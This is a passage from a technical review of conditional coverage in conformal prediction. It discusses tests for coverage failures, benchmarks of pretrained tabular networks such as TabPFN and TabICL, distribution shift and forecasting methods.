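Braun and colleagues then used the test to compare 13 conformal methods on 12 data sets, six with a single outcome and six with two to eight. They trained on 60% of the data, calibrated on 10% and tested on 30%. They used a newer version of TabICL as the classifier and repeated each experiment ten times. The table shows their results for the conformity scores described earlier, averaged over the six data sets with one outcome.

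| Conformity score | Estimated absolute deviation from 90% | Average length or size |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | 0.072 | 1.24 |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 0.054 | 1.21 |
| Minus the estimated density | 0.044 | 1.11 |
| Density rank | 0.042 | 1.35 |
| Estimated distribution function | 0.042 | 1.40 |
| Error divided by estimated spread | 0.028 | 1.22 |

Dividing the error by an estimated spread gave the smallest deviation of all 13 methods, even though scores based on the whole distribution can adapt to more kinds of noise. This is possibly because a spread is easier to estimate than a distribution. Some of the differences may also come from the models, since the scores require different kinds. The six scores rank in almost the same order under worst-slab coverage, which suggests that its bias affects comparisons between scores less than it affects the values.

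Braun and colleagues conclude that better conditional coverage often requires larger prediction sets. The density score produced the smallest sets and a mid-range deviation, which fits this pattern. But dividing by the spread reduced the deviation by 60% compared with the absolute error, without making the intervals longer.

Results were less stable when there were several outcomes to predict. The absolute-error score had an average deviation of 0.070, compared with 0.047 for the best method, which builds its regions around simulated outcomes. Braun and colleagues single out another method based on simulated outcomes, C-PCP, for its good conditional coverage. It averaged 0.057 on four of the data sets but about 0.12 on the other two, where its results varied so much between repetitions that some runs probably failed outright.

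Small differences in such a benchmark may not reflect real differences between methods, because each number is only a lower bound on a method's error. A method can look better than another just because its misses follow a more complicated pattern and the classifier detects less of its error.

### Averaging the estimated deviations

Zhou and colleagues also train a classifier on the coverage indicators, but they measure the deviation by averaging its predictions. Their conditional validity index is

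(1/m) · Σᵢ |h(xᵢ) − (1 − α)|,

where m is the number of evaluation points. They choose the classifier by cross-validation and adjust its probabilities to match the observed frequencies. They then compute the index on the same points they used to train it.

When coverage is perfect, this index equals the classifier's average absolute error, so it is positive unless the classifier predicts exactly 1 − α at every point. Suppose the intervals have perfect 90% coverage and the classifier predicts the observed coverage in groups of 50. The index then equals the weighted group gap, about 0.033. On unseen points, the same classifier's excess risk would average zero in the absolute version and about −0.002 in the squared version.

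A well-chosen classifier has smaller errors, but they still matter. In one of Zhou and colleagues' simulations, with 50 input variables and 500 evaluation points, the estimated coverage was off by 2.4 percentage points on average, even though their model used only the variable that determined the noise. If coverage were perfect, an error of that size would still give an index of 0.024, close to the smallest deviation in the table above.

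Zhou and colleagues prove that the index converges to the true average deviation if the classifier's largest error shrinks to zero. With limited data, noise in the classifier raises the index, while a classifier that is too simple misses real variation and can lower it.

They also split the index into under-coverage and over-coverage, which they present as separate measures of safety and efficiency. Because the split uses absolute deviations, the two parts are again nearly equal whenever marginal coverage is right and the classifier is accurate. Two of their other measures are more useful for finding severe failures: the share of inputs whose estimated coverage is below the target, and the average shortfall among those inputs. In the example where a tenth of the patients have 45% coverage, these would be 10% and 45 percentage points.

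### Choosing a method by its estimated coverage

Zhou and colleagues propose the index mainly for ranking methods, where an upward bias matters less if it is similar for all of them. Their procedure splits the data in half at random five times. Each time, it trains every candidate method on one half and computes the index on the other. It then selects the method with the lowest average index and retrains it on all the data.

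Zhou and colleagues tested the ranking on four simulated populations with 2,000 examples and nine methods, for which they could compute the true coverage. The rank correlation, which gave more weight to pairs of methods with very different true performance, was 0.90 for two of the populations and about 0.79 for the two with heavy-tailed noise. The estimated and true top three overlapped by between 58%, where several methods performed almost equally well, and 92%, where the noise varied with the input. Logistic regression, which can only represent a steady increase or decrease in each variable, ranked the methods poorly when the true mean was nonlinear. Zhou and colleagues recommend at least 400 evaluation points.

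On real medical spending data, constant-width intervals covered 90% of outcomes overall but only 44% in the worst slab. The procedure selected intervals based on the error divided by an estimated spread, which raised worst-slab coverage to 80% and shortened the average interval from 34.5 to 23.3. Both worst-slab figures come from the biased version, but the bias cannot plausibly explain the 36-point difference.

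A classifier can also show where the intervals fail. Zhou and colleagues found that constant-width intervals for hourly bicycle rentals covered too many outcomes at night but less than 60% at some rush hours on warm days. Conformalized quantile regression removed most of this under-coverage.

Zhou and colleagues checked the classifiers by grouping held-out points according to predicted coverage and comparing the predictions with the observed coverage in each group. The average difference was usually below one percentage point. The predictions must pass this check to be trusted, but passing does not show that they capture how coverage varies between inputs. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier that predicts the marginal coverage for every input would also pass.

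The same weakness affects an earlier method from Huang, Lam and Zhang's *Conditional Coverage Estimation for High-Quality Prediction Intervals*, in which a network outputs an interval and an estimate of its coverage. They call the estimate calibrated if it matches the observed coverage among all inputs with the same estimate. In their example, x is uniform between 0 and 1, and the outcome is always zero for x up to 0.95 and uniform between 0 and 1 beyond that. The shortest 95% interval is the single point zero. An estimate of 95% for every input would be calibrated, even though the true coverage is 100% in the first region and 0% in the second. Huang and colleagues prove that only the true conditional coverage is calibrated within every subset of inputs that has positive probability. Their training loss does penalise the constant estimate, because it is the negative log-likelihood of the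 coverage indicators, and its expected value is lowest when the estimate equals the true coverage at each input.

### Images and text

The excess-risk test needs only a classifier that suits the inputs. For images or text, Braun and colleagues recommend either a strong classifier for that type of data or a classifier for tabular data applied to features from a pretrained network. In an experiment on small photographs in 100 categories, they reused the network that made the original predictions and trained only a new final layer to predict coverage. This saves computation, but the test may then miss failures related to something the network ignores.

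In their image experiments, which used sets of possible labels instead of numerical intervals, the choice of loss made a large difference. For one method on handwritten digits, the estimated absolute deviation was 0.150, a large violation. With log-loss, the excess risk was −0.216, so the classifier did worse than the constant prediction, probably because log-loss heavily penalises confident mistakes. Someone who had computed only the log-loss estimate might have concluded that coverage was fine.

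### When the result is near zero

An excess risk well above its standard error is evidence that conditional coverage fails. A result near zero means only that this classifier, with this many test points, could not predict the misses. A stronger classifier or a larger test set might still reveal a pattern, so it makes sense to try a second kind of classifier before relying on the result, and to report both results.

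Poor coverage in small groups is especially easy to miss. If 1% of patients have 50% coverage, their shortfall adds only 0.004 to the average absolute deviation, about half the standard error with 1,500 test points. Only 15 of those points would come from the group, too few for a classifier to learn much about it. A hospital concerned about such a group should collect data from enough test patients in it to measure their coverage directly.

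Even with more test data, a near-zero result would not prove that coverage is correct at every input, because coverage could change so abruptly between neighbouring inputs that no classifier could learn the pattern from a finite sample. For example, if a method returned empty intervals for weights with certain last digits, a classifier that treats weight as an ordinary number would probably miss the pattern, while one given those digits as a separate input could find it easily.

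## How well do the intervals of current networks hold up?

For data in tables, such as patient records, many of the most accurate networks in 2026 need no training on the user's own data. Two examples are TabPFN-v3, which Ye and colleagues used in their bootstrap tests, and TabICLv2. Developers trained both networks in advance on many synthetic data sets. The user supplies labelled examples, called the context, and new inputs, and the network returns a conditional distribution for each new input. TabPFN-v3, trained with cross-entropy, gives probabilities for 5,000 bins. TabICLv2, trained with the pinball loss, gives 999 quantiles, from the 0.1% to the 99.9% level.

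Both networks approximate a Bayesian calculation that averages over all the processes that could have generated the synthetic data, giving more weight to those that fit the context. This average accounts for model uncertainty as well as noise, but its intervals can still have the wrong coverage if the user's data are unlike the synthetic data.

### Corrected and uncorrected regions

Park, Park and Chang (2026), in *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models*, tested how much these distributions gain from conformal correction. They turned each network's output into a density. If the output was a set of bins, they divided each bin's probability by its width. If it was a set of quantiles, they divided the 0.1% probability between neighbouring quantiles by the distance between them. The uncorrected region is the highest-density region that holds 95% of the predicted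 probability. The corrected region instead uses density ranks and a conformal threshold. In one simulation, the threshold for TabPFN-v3 approached 0.968, so the region had to hold about 96.8% of the predicted probability to contain 95% of the outcomes.

Both methods had 1,536 labelled examples. The uncorrected method used all of them as context, while the corrected one used 512 as context and 1,024 for calibration. Park and colleagues simulated nine populations, repeated each experiment ten times, and measured coverage at each of 256 test inputs by drawing 1,000 outcomes. The error in the table is the average absolute difference between coverage at an input and 95%, in percentage points. "Mixed noise" comes mostly from a narrow distribution and occasionally from a much wider one.

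| Simulated population | TabPFN-v3, uncorrected coverage | Error, uncorrected | Error, corrected | TabICLv2, uncorrected coverage | Error, uncorrected | Error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave, skewed noise, 1 input | 91.9% | 3.6 | 2.2 | 94.2% | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Wave, mixed noise, 1 input | 89.8% | 5.4 | 2.2 | 93.5% | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Steps, normal noise, 1 input | 91.6% | 3.5 | 1.7 | 92.9% | 3.2 | 3.2 |
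| Mixed noise, 5 inputs | 89.1% | 6.0 | 2.2 | 93.1% | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Mixed noise, 10 inputs | 88.2% | 6.9 | 1.6 | 93.4% | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Mixed noise, 20 inputs | 89.6% | 5.5 | 2.1 | 93.1% | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Two equal peaks, 1 input | 94.5% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 97.9% | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| Two unequal peaks, 1 input | 92.4% | 2.6 | 1.6 | 94.9% | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Two peaks, varying weights, 2 inputs | 93.2% | 2.1 | 1.6 | 95.8% | 2.0 | 2.5 |
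| Average | 91.2% | 4.1 | 1.8 | 94.3% | 2.6 | 2.5 |

The correction brought average coverage to between 94.7% and 95.4% in every case. It more than halved TabPFN-v3's conditional error but hardly changed TabICLv2's. Before the correction, TabPFN-v3's marginal coverage was off by an average of 3.8 points, almost as much as its conditional error of 4.1, so its regions were too small nearly everywhere and a single threshold could enlarge them all. TabICLv2's marginal coverage was off by only 1.5 points, and much of its error was variation between inputs, which a single threshold cannot remove.

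Without correction, TabPFN-v3's average error was 4.1 points with 512 context examples and still 4.1 points with three times as many. For TabICLv2, tripling the context reduced the error from 3.3 to 2.6 points, and using the extra labels for calibration instead reduced it to 2.5. Even perfect density ranks would leave an error of about 0.8 points in this design, because the threshold and the 1,000 outcomes at each input both vary by chance.

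In four of the 18 combinations of network and population, the uncorrected region had the lower conditional error. The contrast with marginal coverage was clearest for TabICLv2 on the wave with skewed noise, where the correction moved coverage from 94.2% to 95.3% but raised the conditional error from 3.0 to 3.4. The error rose because the corrected method had a smaller context. When Park and colleagues gave both methods the same 512 examples as context, the correction lowered the error from 4.3 to 3.4. The smaller context also explains the higher error for TabICLv2 on the two unequal peaks. In the other two combinations, the correction itself also raised the error, by less than 0.1 points.

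Raising coverage can make regions much longer when the noise has rare wide draws. For the mixed noise with five inputs, the average length of TabPFN-v3's regions grew from 0.92 to 2.10 as their coverage rose from 89% to 95%. On populations with two peaks, the corrected regions could leave out the gap between the peaks, which made them 15% to 56% shorter than conformalized quantile regression intervals computed from the same network outputs. They were shorter than those from Sesia and Romano's method by about the same amount.

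### Journals, anime and insurance claims

Park and colleagues then ran the same comparison on three real data sets. The networks predicted a citation index for academic journals, ratings of Japanese animated series, and the size of insurance claims. Coverage at a single input is unknown for real data, so they divided the test inputs into ten clusters and averaged the absolute difference between each cluster's coverage and 95%, weighted by cluster size.

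| Data set and network | Coverage, uncorrected | Coverage, corrected | Group error, uncorrected | Group error, corrected | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journals, TabPFN-v3 | 91.5% | 94.8% | 3.7 | 1.7 | +26% |
| Journals, TabICLv2 | 92.9% | 94.9% | 2.8 | 1.7 | +23% |
| Anime, TabPFN-v3 | 88.5% | 95.0% | 6.6 | 2.4 | +26% |
| Anime, TabICLv2 | 91.4% | 95.0% | 4.2 | 2.5 | +9% |
| Claims, TabPFN-v3 | 92.9% | 94.9% | 2.2 | 1.5 | +17% |
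| Claims, TabICLv2 | 93.8% | 95.1% | 1.5 | 1.6 | +11% |

The correction lowered the group error in five of the six comparisons. The exception was TabICLv2 on insurance claims, where the result depends on how one draws the groups. Park and colleagues tried 30 groupings, and the correction lowered the error in 17 of them.

The averages also obscure the clusters that the correction did not improve. With TabICLv2, it reduced the error in only five of the ten clusters on each data set. The threshold rises for all clusters, so one that already has 95% coverage ends up with too much.

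### How many labels to hold back

Users must divide a fixed number of labelled examples between context and calibration. A common rule is to keep 80% for context. Park and colleagues compared this with keeping only a third, using the nine simulated populations and 50 repetitions. Keeping a third raised the number of calibration examples from 307 to 1,024 and cut the average error in marginal coverage from about 1.0 to 0.55 percentage points for both networks. The error fell in all 18 combinations of network and population. This reduction is almost exactly what the Beta distribution of conformal coverage predicts for calibration sets of those sizes.

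Conditional error rose in 14 of the 18 combinations when more labels were held back for calibration. On average it was unchanged for TabPFN-v3, at 1.7 points, and rose from 2.2 to 2.5 points for TabICLv2, whose distributions worsened more with the smaller context. Park and colleagues recommend larger calibration sets when stable coverage is the priority. They illustrate this with the ten-input population, one of the few where holding back more labels also improved conditional coverage. Their full results give users who care about coverage at individual inputs no reason to abandon the 80% rule.

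### Eighty-one data sets

Park and colleagues used only three real data sets and selected some of their simulated populations after exploratory runs. In *TABRELIBENCH*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of networks on 81 real regression data sets. They sampled up to 10,000 rows from each, used half as context or training data and half for testing, and repeated this five times. They targeted 90% coverage and took equal-tailed intervals directly from the predicted distributions, without correction.

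They measured the error in marginal coverage and the error in coverage on the worst slab. Here a slab is defined by a single input variable and holds at least a fifth of the points. They searched for the worst slab on one half of the test set and measured its coverage on the other half, which avoids the usual downward bias in the coverage estimate. The table gives the median sum of the two errors, in percentage points, and each method's average rank among 12 methods. The last three rows show conventional methods fitted to each data set. BART is a Bayesian model built from many small trees, RealMLP is a network trained with the pinball loss, and XGBoost uses boosted trees with the same loss.

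| Method | Median total error | Average rank, marginal error | Average rank, worst-slab error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causilo | 5.0 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| TabICLv2 | 5.4 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| TabPFN-v2 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| TabPFN-v3.5 | 5.6 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| TabDPT 1.3 | 5.8 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| TabPFN-v2.5 | 6.1 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| TabPFN-v3 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| BART | 9.8 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| RealMLP, tuned | 11.3 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
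| XGBoost, tuned | 23.7 | 10.5 | 10.5 |

All seven pretrained networks had lower errors of both kinds than every conventional method. Their intervals were also narrower than BART's. BART came close to the target in the worst slab only because it covered too many outcomes overall. RealMLP's intervals could be as narrow as those of the pretrained networks, but they covered too few outcomes, which is the usual problem with quantile networks trained on limited data.

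Chance could account for much of a total error of 5 or 6 points. A data set with 1,000 rows leaves 250 test points for measuring marginal coverage and perhaps 50 in the worst slab. Perfect 90% intervals would then have a measured total error of about 5 points. Chance may also partly explain why coverage errors were larger on smaller data sets, since those have smaller test sets.

The ranking of pretrained networks means little for any one data set. Zhao and colleagues separated the differences between networks that recur when the data are split again from those that do not. Recurring differences made up less than 5% of the variation in worst-slab error in a single split that was specific to each pairing of network and data set.

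They also applied nine conformal corrections, including conformalized quantile regression, rectified scores and several local methods. The corrections used half of the test data for calibration, so the networks kept their full context. Conformalized quantile regression changed the marginal coverage of most pretrained networks only slightly, because that coverage was already near 90%, but worst-slab coverage often fell. None of the nine reduced the worst-slab error consistently across networks and coverage levels, and some of the local methods returned more infinite intervals at high coverage levels.

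This seems to contradict the large gains that Park and colleagues report for TabPFN-v3, but the two experiments differ. TabPFN-v3 did under-cover in the larger benchmark, and the correction widened its intervals there too. Park and colleagues aimed for 95% coverage, which depends more on the tails, and used at most 1,536 examples as context instead of up to 5,000. Their use of highest-density regions may also matter, because these regions select outcomes with high estimated density, including some whose density is overestimated. Equal-tailed intervals don't select for such errors.

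### When the inputs change

So far the test data have resembled the labelled data. In practice the two can differ, for example when a hospital starts to admit older patients or a network is used at a different hospital. If the distribution of the inputs changes but F(y|x) stays the same, the change is called a covariate shift.

Coverage at an input, c(x), depends only on the interval at x and on F(y|x), so covariate shift leaves it alone. The shift changes only the weights in the average:

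new marginal coverage = E_new[c(X)],

where E_new averages over the new inputs. If c(x) is 90% at every input, the average is 90% whatever the weights. If c(x) varies, marginal coverage can rise or fall.

Take the constant interval of ±3.85 from the example with a quiet and a noisy half. It covers almost 100% of outcomes at quiet inputs and 80% at noisy ones, for an average of 90%. If 90% of inputs become noisy, it covers

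0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 80% = 82%.

The conditional intervals, ±1.64 and ±4.93, still cover 90% under the shift. Varying an interval's length with the input does not guarantee this. When the spread on the quiet half was estimated at twice its true value, the normalized conformal intervals covered 99% on that half and 81% on the other, and the same shift would lower their marginal coverage to 83%.

If no input becomes more than r times as common, the miss rate cannot exceed rα. In the example, noisy inputs become 1.8 times as common, so the bound is 18%. The constant interval's miss rate is almost exactly 18%, because nearly all of its misses were already at noisy inputs.

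*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* proposes restoring marginal coverage by weighting each calibration score by how much more common its input has become, if the user knows this. Here the noisy scores would get nine times the total weight of the quiet ones, and the constant interval would widen to ±4.78. In practice, the user has to estimate the weights. The method of Gibbs and colleagues avoids this estimation by guaranteeing coverage under every shift in a class chosen in advance.

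None of this helps with inputs that never occurred before. Coverage at "almost every" input means almost every input of the original population, so a shift to patients outside the old age range can change coverage even if it was exact for everyone in the old population. For a real network, c(x) is likely to be worst where training examples were scarce, and most of the new inputs after a shift may fall there.

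### When the outcomes change

If F(y|x) changes, conditional coverage fails too. An interval from l(x) to u(x) then has coverage F_new(u(x)|x) − F_new(l(x)|x), which need not be 90%. Suppose a new blood-pressure monitor raises the standard deviation of normally distributed noise by half for every patient. The old 90% intervals would cover 73% of readings. If the monitor instead added one standard deviation to every reading, they would cover 74%.

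The inputs look the same as before in both cases, so the hospital can't detect the problem by checking them. It needs new labelled outcomes both to notice the change and to recalibrate. Until it recalibrates, the conformal guarantee doesn't apply, because the old calibration scores and the new score are no longer exchangeable.

### Tests under shift in 2020 and 2023

Kompa, Snoek and Beam measured coverage in an early large study, *Empirical Frequentist Coverage of Deep Learning Uncertainty Quantification Procedures* (2020). They built 95% intervals on nine regression data sets, with no shift between training and test data. Intervals from ensembles of 40 networks covered 39% to 92% of outcomes, depending on the data set. Intervals from dropout covered 36% to 92%, and those from variational Bayesian networks covered 91% to 98%.

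The low coverage figures are weak evidence against ensembles themselves. Kompa and colleagues used the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the 40 networks' predictions as the ends of each interval. This gives confidence intervals for the mean, which leave out the noise, so we would expect them to cover too few outcomes.

Kompa and colleagues tested coverage under shift on image classification, where the prediction is a set of labels instead of an interval. On unaltered handwritten digits, every method's 95% sets contained the right digit more than 99% of the time. When they rotated the digits by 15 to 180 degrees, average coverage fell to 52% for ensembles. Variational networks kept 71%, but their sets contained almost five of the ten digits. Shifting small colour photographs sideways did much less harm, and coverage stayed between 92% and 98%. The sets usually grew as the images became more distorted,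 but under stronger corruption they didn't grow enough to maintain coverage.

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, studied this question for regression. They assembled eight image data sets with numerical outcomes and made additional versions of two of them, including versions with no shift. Each data set had between 6,592 and 20,614 training images. They compared five ways to build 90% intervals: constant-width conformal intervals, quantile regression, a mean-variance network, and ensembles of five networks with and without a variance output. They then corrected every method's intervals on validation data from the training population, using the procedure of Romano and colleagues.

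With no shift between training and test data, all five methods covered close to 90%. In one test with a shift, the networks were trained to count cells in synthetic microscope images with 50 to 150 cells, then tested on images with 1 to 200. The ensemble of mean-variance networks covered about 59%, and a single mean-variance network about 54%. If the test counts are spread evenly and coverage inside the training range stayed at 90%, the ensemble covered only about 27% of the images outside that range. When Gustafsson and colleagues narrowed the range of training counts in steps, coverage fell each time.

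The table gives their results on the six real data sets.

| Outcome to predict | Difference between training and test data | Coverage of the five methods |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth of a region, from satellite images | Different African countries | 82% to 89% |
| Brain tumour area in a scan slice | Different scans, split at random | 82% to 89% |
| Volume of the heart's left chamber | Trained on contracted hearts, tested on filled ones | 60% to 80% |
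| Area of a skin lesion | Trained on Austrian images, tested on Australian ones | At most 82% |
| Area of cell nuclei in tissue | Different hospitals and staining | Mostly 55% to 70% |
| Area of buildings, from the air | Trained on two American cities, tested on rural Europe | At most 81% |

No method reached 90% coverage on any of them. The conformal correction did not change this because its validation images came from the training population. Ensembles performed best overall, but the constant-width conformal intervals clearly had the best coverage on the tissue images.

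The benchmark does not separate covariate shift from a change in F(y|x). In the cell images, the picture nearly determines the count, so the shift is almost entirely in the inputs. For tissue from another hospital, both the inputs and F(y|x) may have changed. The heart data are harder to classify, because choosing frames by the phase of the heartbeat may also change which volumes go with a given image. The distinction matters to users because better conditional intervals could help with the cells inside the old range, but only new labels would reveal a change in how images relate to outcomes.

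Gustafsson and colleagues also tested networks that make no prediction for unusual images. They fitted a mixture of normal distributions to the network's internal features and rejected any image that was less typical than 95% of the validation images. On the cell images, the mean-variance network made predictions for 54% of the test images, roughly the share inside the old range, and its coverage rose from 54% to 89%. On the heart images, it made predictions for 71%, and coverage rose only from 73% to 75%. They could not explain why the approach worked on synthetic images and failed on real ones.

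Haußmann and colleagues showed in a 2026 comparison that newer work has not removed the basic difficulty for inputs outside the training range. Park and colleagues leave to future work the question of how a mismatch between synthetic and real data affects the pretrained tabular networks.

### Forecasting

In forecasting, the condition is what the forecaster has observed so far, such as recent outcomes, the time of day or the wind speed. Successive errors are related, so they are generally not exchangeable, and the ordinary conformal guarantee does not apply even when the process generating the series stays the same.

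Measuring coverage in a moving window, such as the last 100 hours, can reveal a failure that the overall average hides. If quiet and noisy weeks alternate, the constant interval has 90% coverage over the year, but its coverage over 100 hours will be almost 100% in some weeks and 80% in others. However, coverage in short windows also varies by chance. If misses are independent, coverage over 100 hours has a standard error of 3 percentage points, and the lowest coverage among ten separate windows would average about 85% even for perfect intervals.

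Some methods use recent misses to adjust the interval. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès proposed in 2021, changes the non-coverage level after each outcome. If α_t is the level at time t, the next level is

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − miss_t),

where miss_t is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the level from 0.1 to 0.055, which widens the next interval, and each covered outcome then raises it by 0.005. The level settles only if there are about nine covered outcomes per miss, so long-run coverage approaches 90% even if the series changes.

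Coverage over a moving window is still an average over time. A forecaster could repeatedly return the whole number line for nine hours and an empty set for the tenth, and every ten-hour window would have exactly 90% coverage. A test that uses moving windows therefore also needs to check whether coverage depends on what the forecaster knew.

He and Yang (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting*, aim for coverage given the current inputs. Their forecaster uses a fixed number of recent observations, and zero is allowed, which covers a pretrained network. They record its past errors R_t and weight each by how similar the inputs X_t at that time were to the current inputs x:

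F̂(u|x) = Σ K(X_t − x) · 1{R_t ≤ u} / Σ K(X_t − x),

where K is a kernel, as in local conformal calibration. The 90% interval runs from the forecast plus the 5% quantile of this distribution to the forecast plus its 95% quantile. Because similar observations become scarce with many inputs, He and Yang allow the user to compute similarity from a few important inputs and still forecast with all of them. The coverage result then refers only to those few.

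If a forecast covered ten hours, and each hourly interval had 90% coverage with independent misses, all ten intervals would contain the true values only 35% of the time. The simple remedy is to use ten 99% intervals. He and Yang instead combine the ten errors into one score. They divide each squared error by the recent average squared error for forecasts that far ahead, so that the later hours, where errors are usually larger, don't dominate the score. They then average the ten ratios. The prediction region contains every ten-hour path whose score is below the local 90% quantile.

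They prove that the error in coverage at a given x is at most a constant times

n^(−s/(2s + d)) + √(D/n).

Here n is the number of past scores, d the number of inputs used for similarity, s a smoothness measure of at most 1, and D the span of observations that enter one score. With s = 1, halving the first term takes 8 times as much data for one input and 16 times as much for two. The second term arises because neighbouring scores share most of their observations. It can be large. For a forecaster that uses the last 100 observations and about 4,000 past errors, the square root is 0.16. He and Yang show that no method can improve on the combined rate for all scores of a given span, although some scores with the same span are easier to calibrate.

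Each simulated series had 5,000 time points, and the last 1,000 served as the test. For one-step forecasts, the study compared two versions of its method with nine others, including adaptive conformal inference. It also used hourly output from a wind farm and hourly demand for shared bicycles. To measure conditional coverage, it divided the range of one or two inputs into three or four regions and averaged the absolute differences between each region's coverage and 90%. Overall, its methods deviated less than the alternatives, and their interval widths were competitive. The simulated forecasts came from linear regression and random forests, so these comparisons test the calibration step and not neural networks.

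Even perfect intervals would show some deviation in this measure by chance, averaging about 1.3 percentage points for one-step forecasts with 1,000 test points in three equal regions. A more serious limit is the assumption that the series is stationary, meaning that its distribution does not change over time. If a wind farm replaces its turbines, past forecast errors in similar weather no longer describe the errors with the new turbines. Comparing input regions over the whole test period could hide this change, while a moving window would show coverage falling after the replacement.
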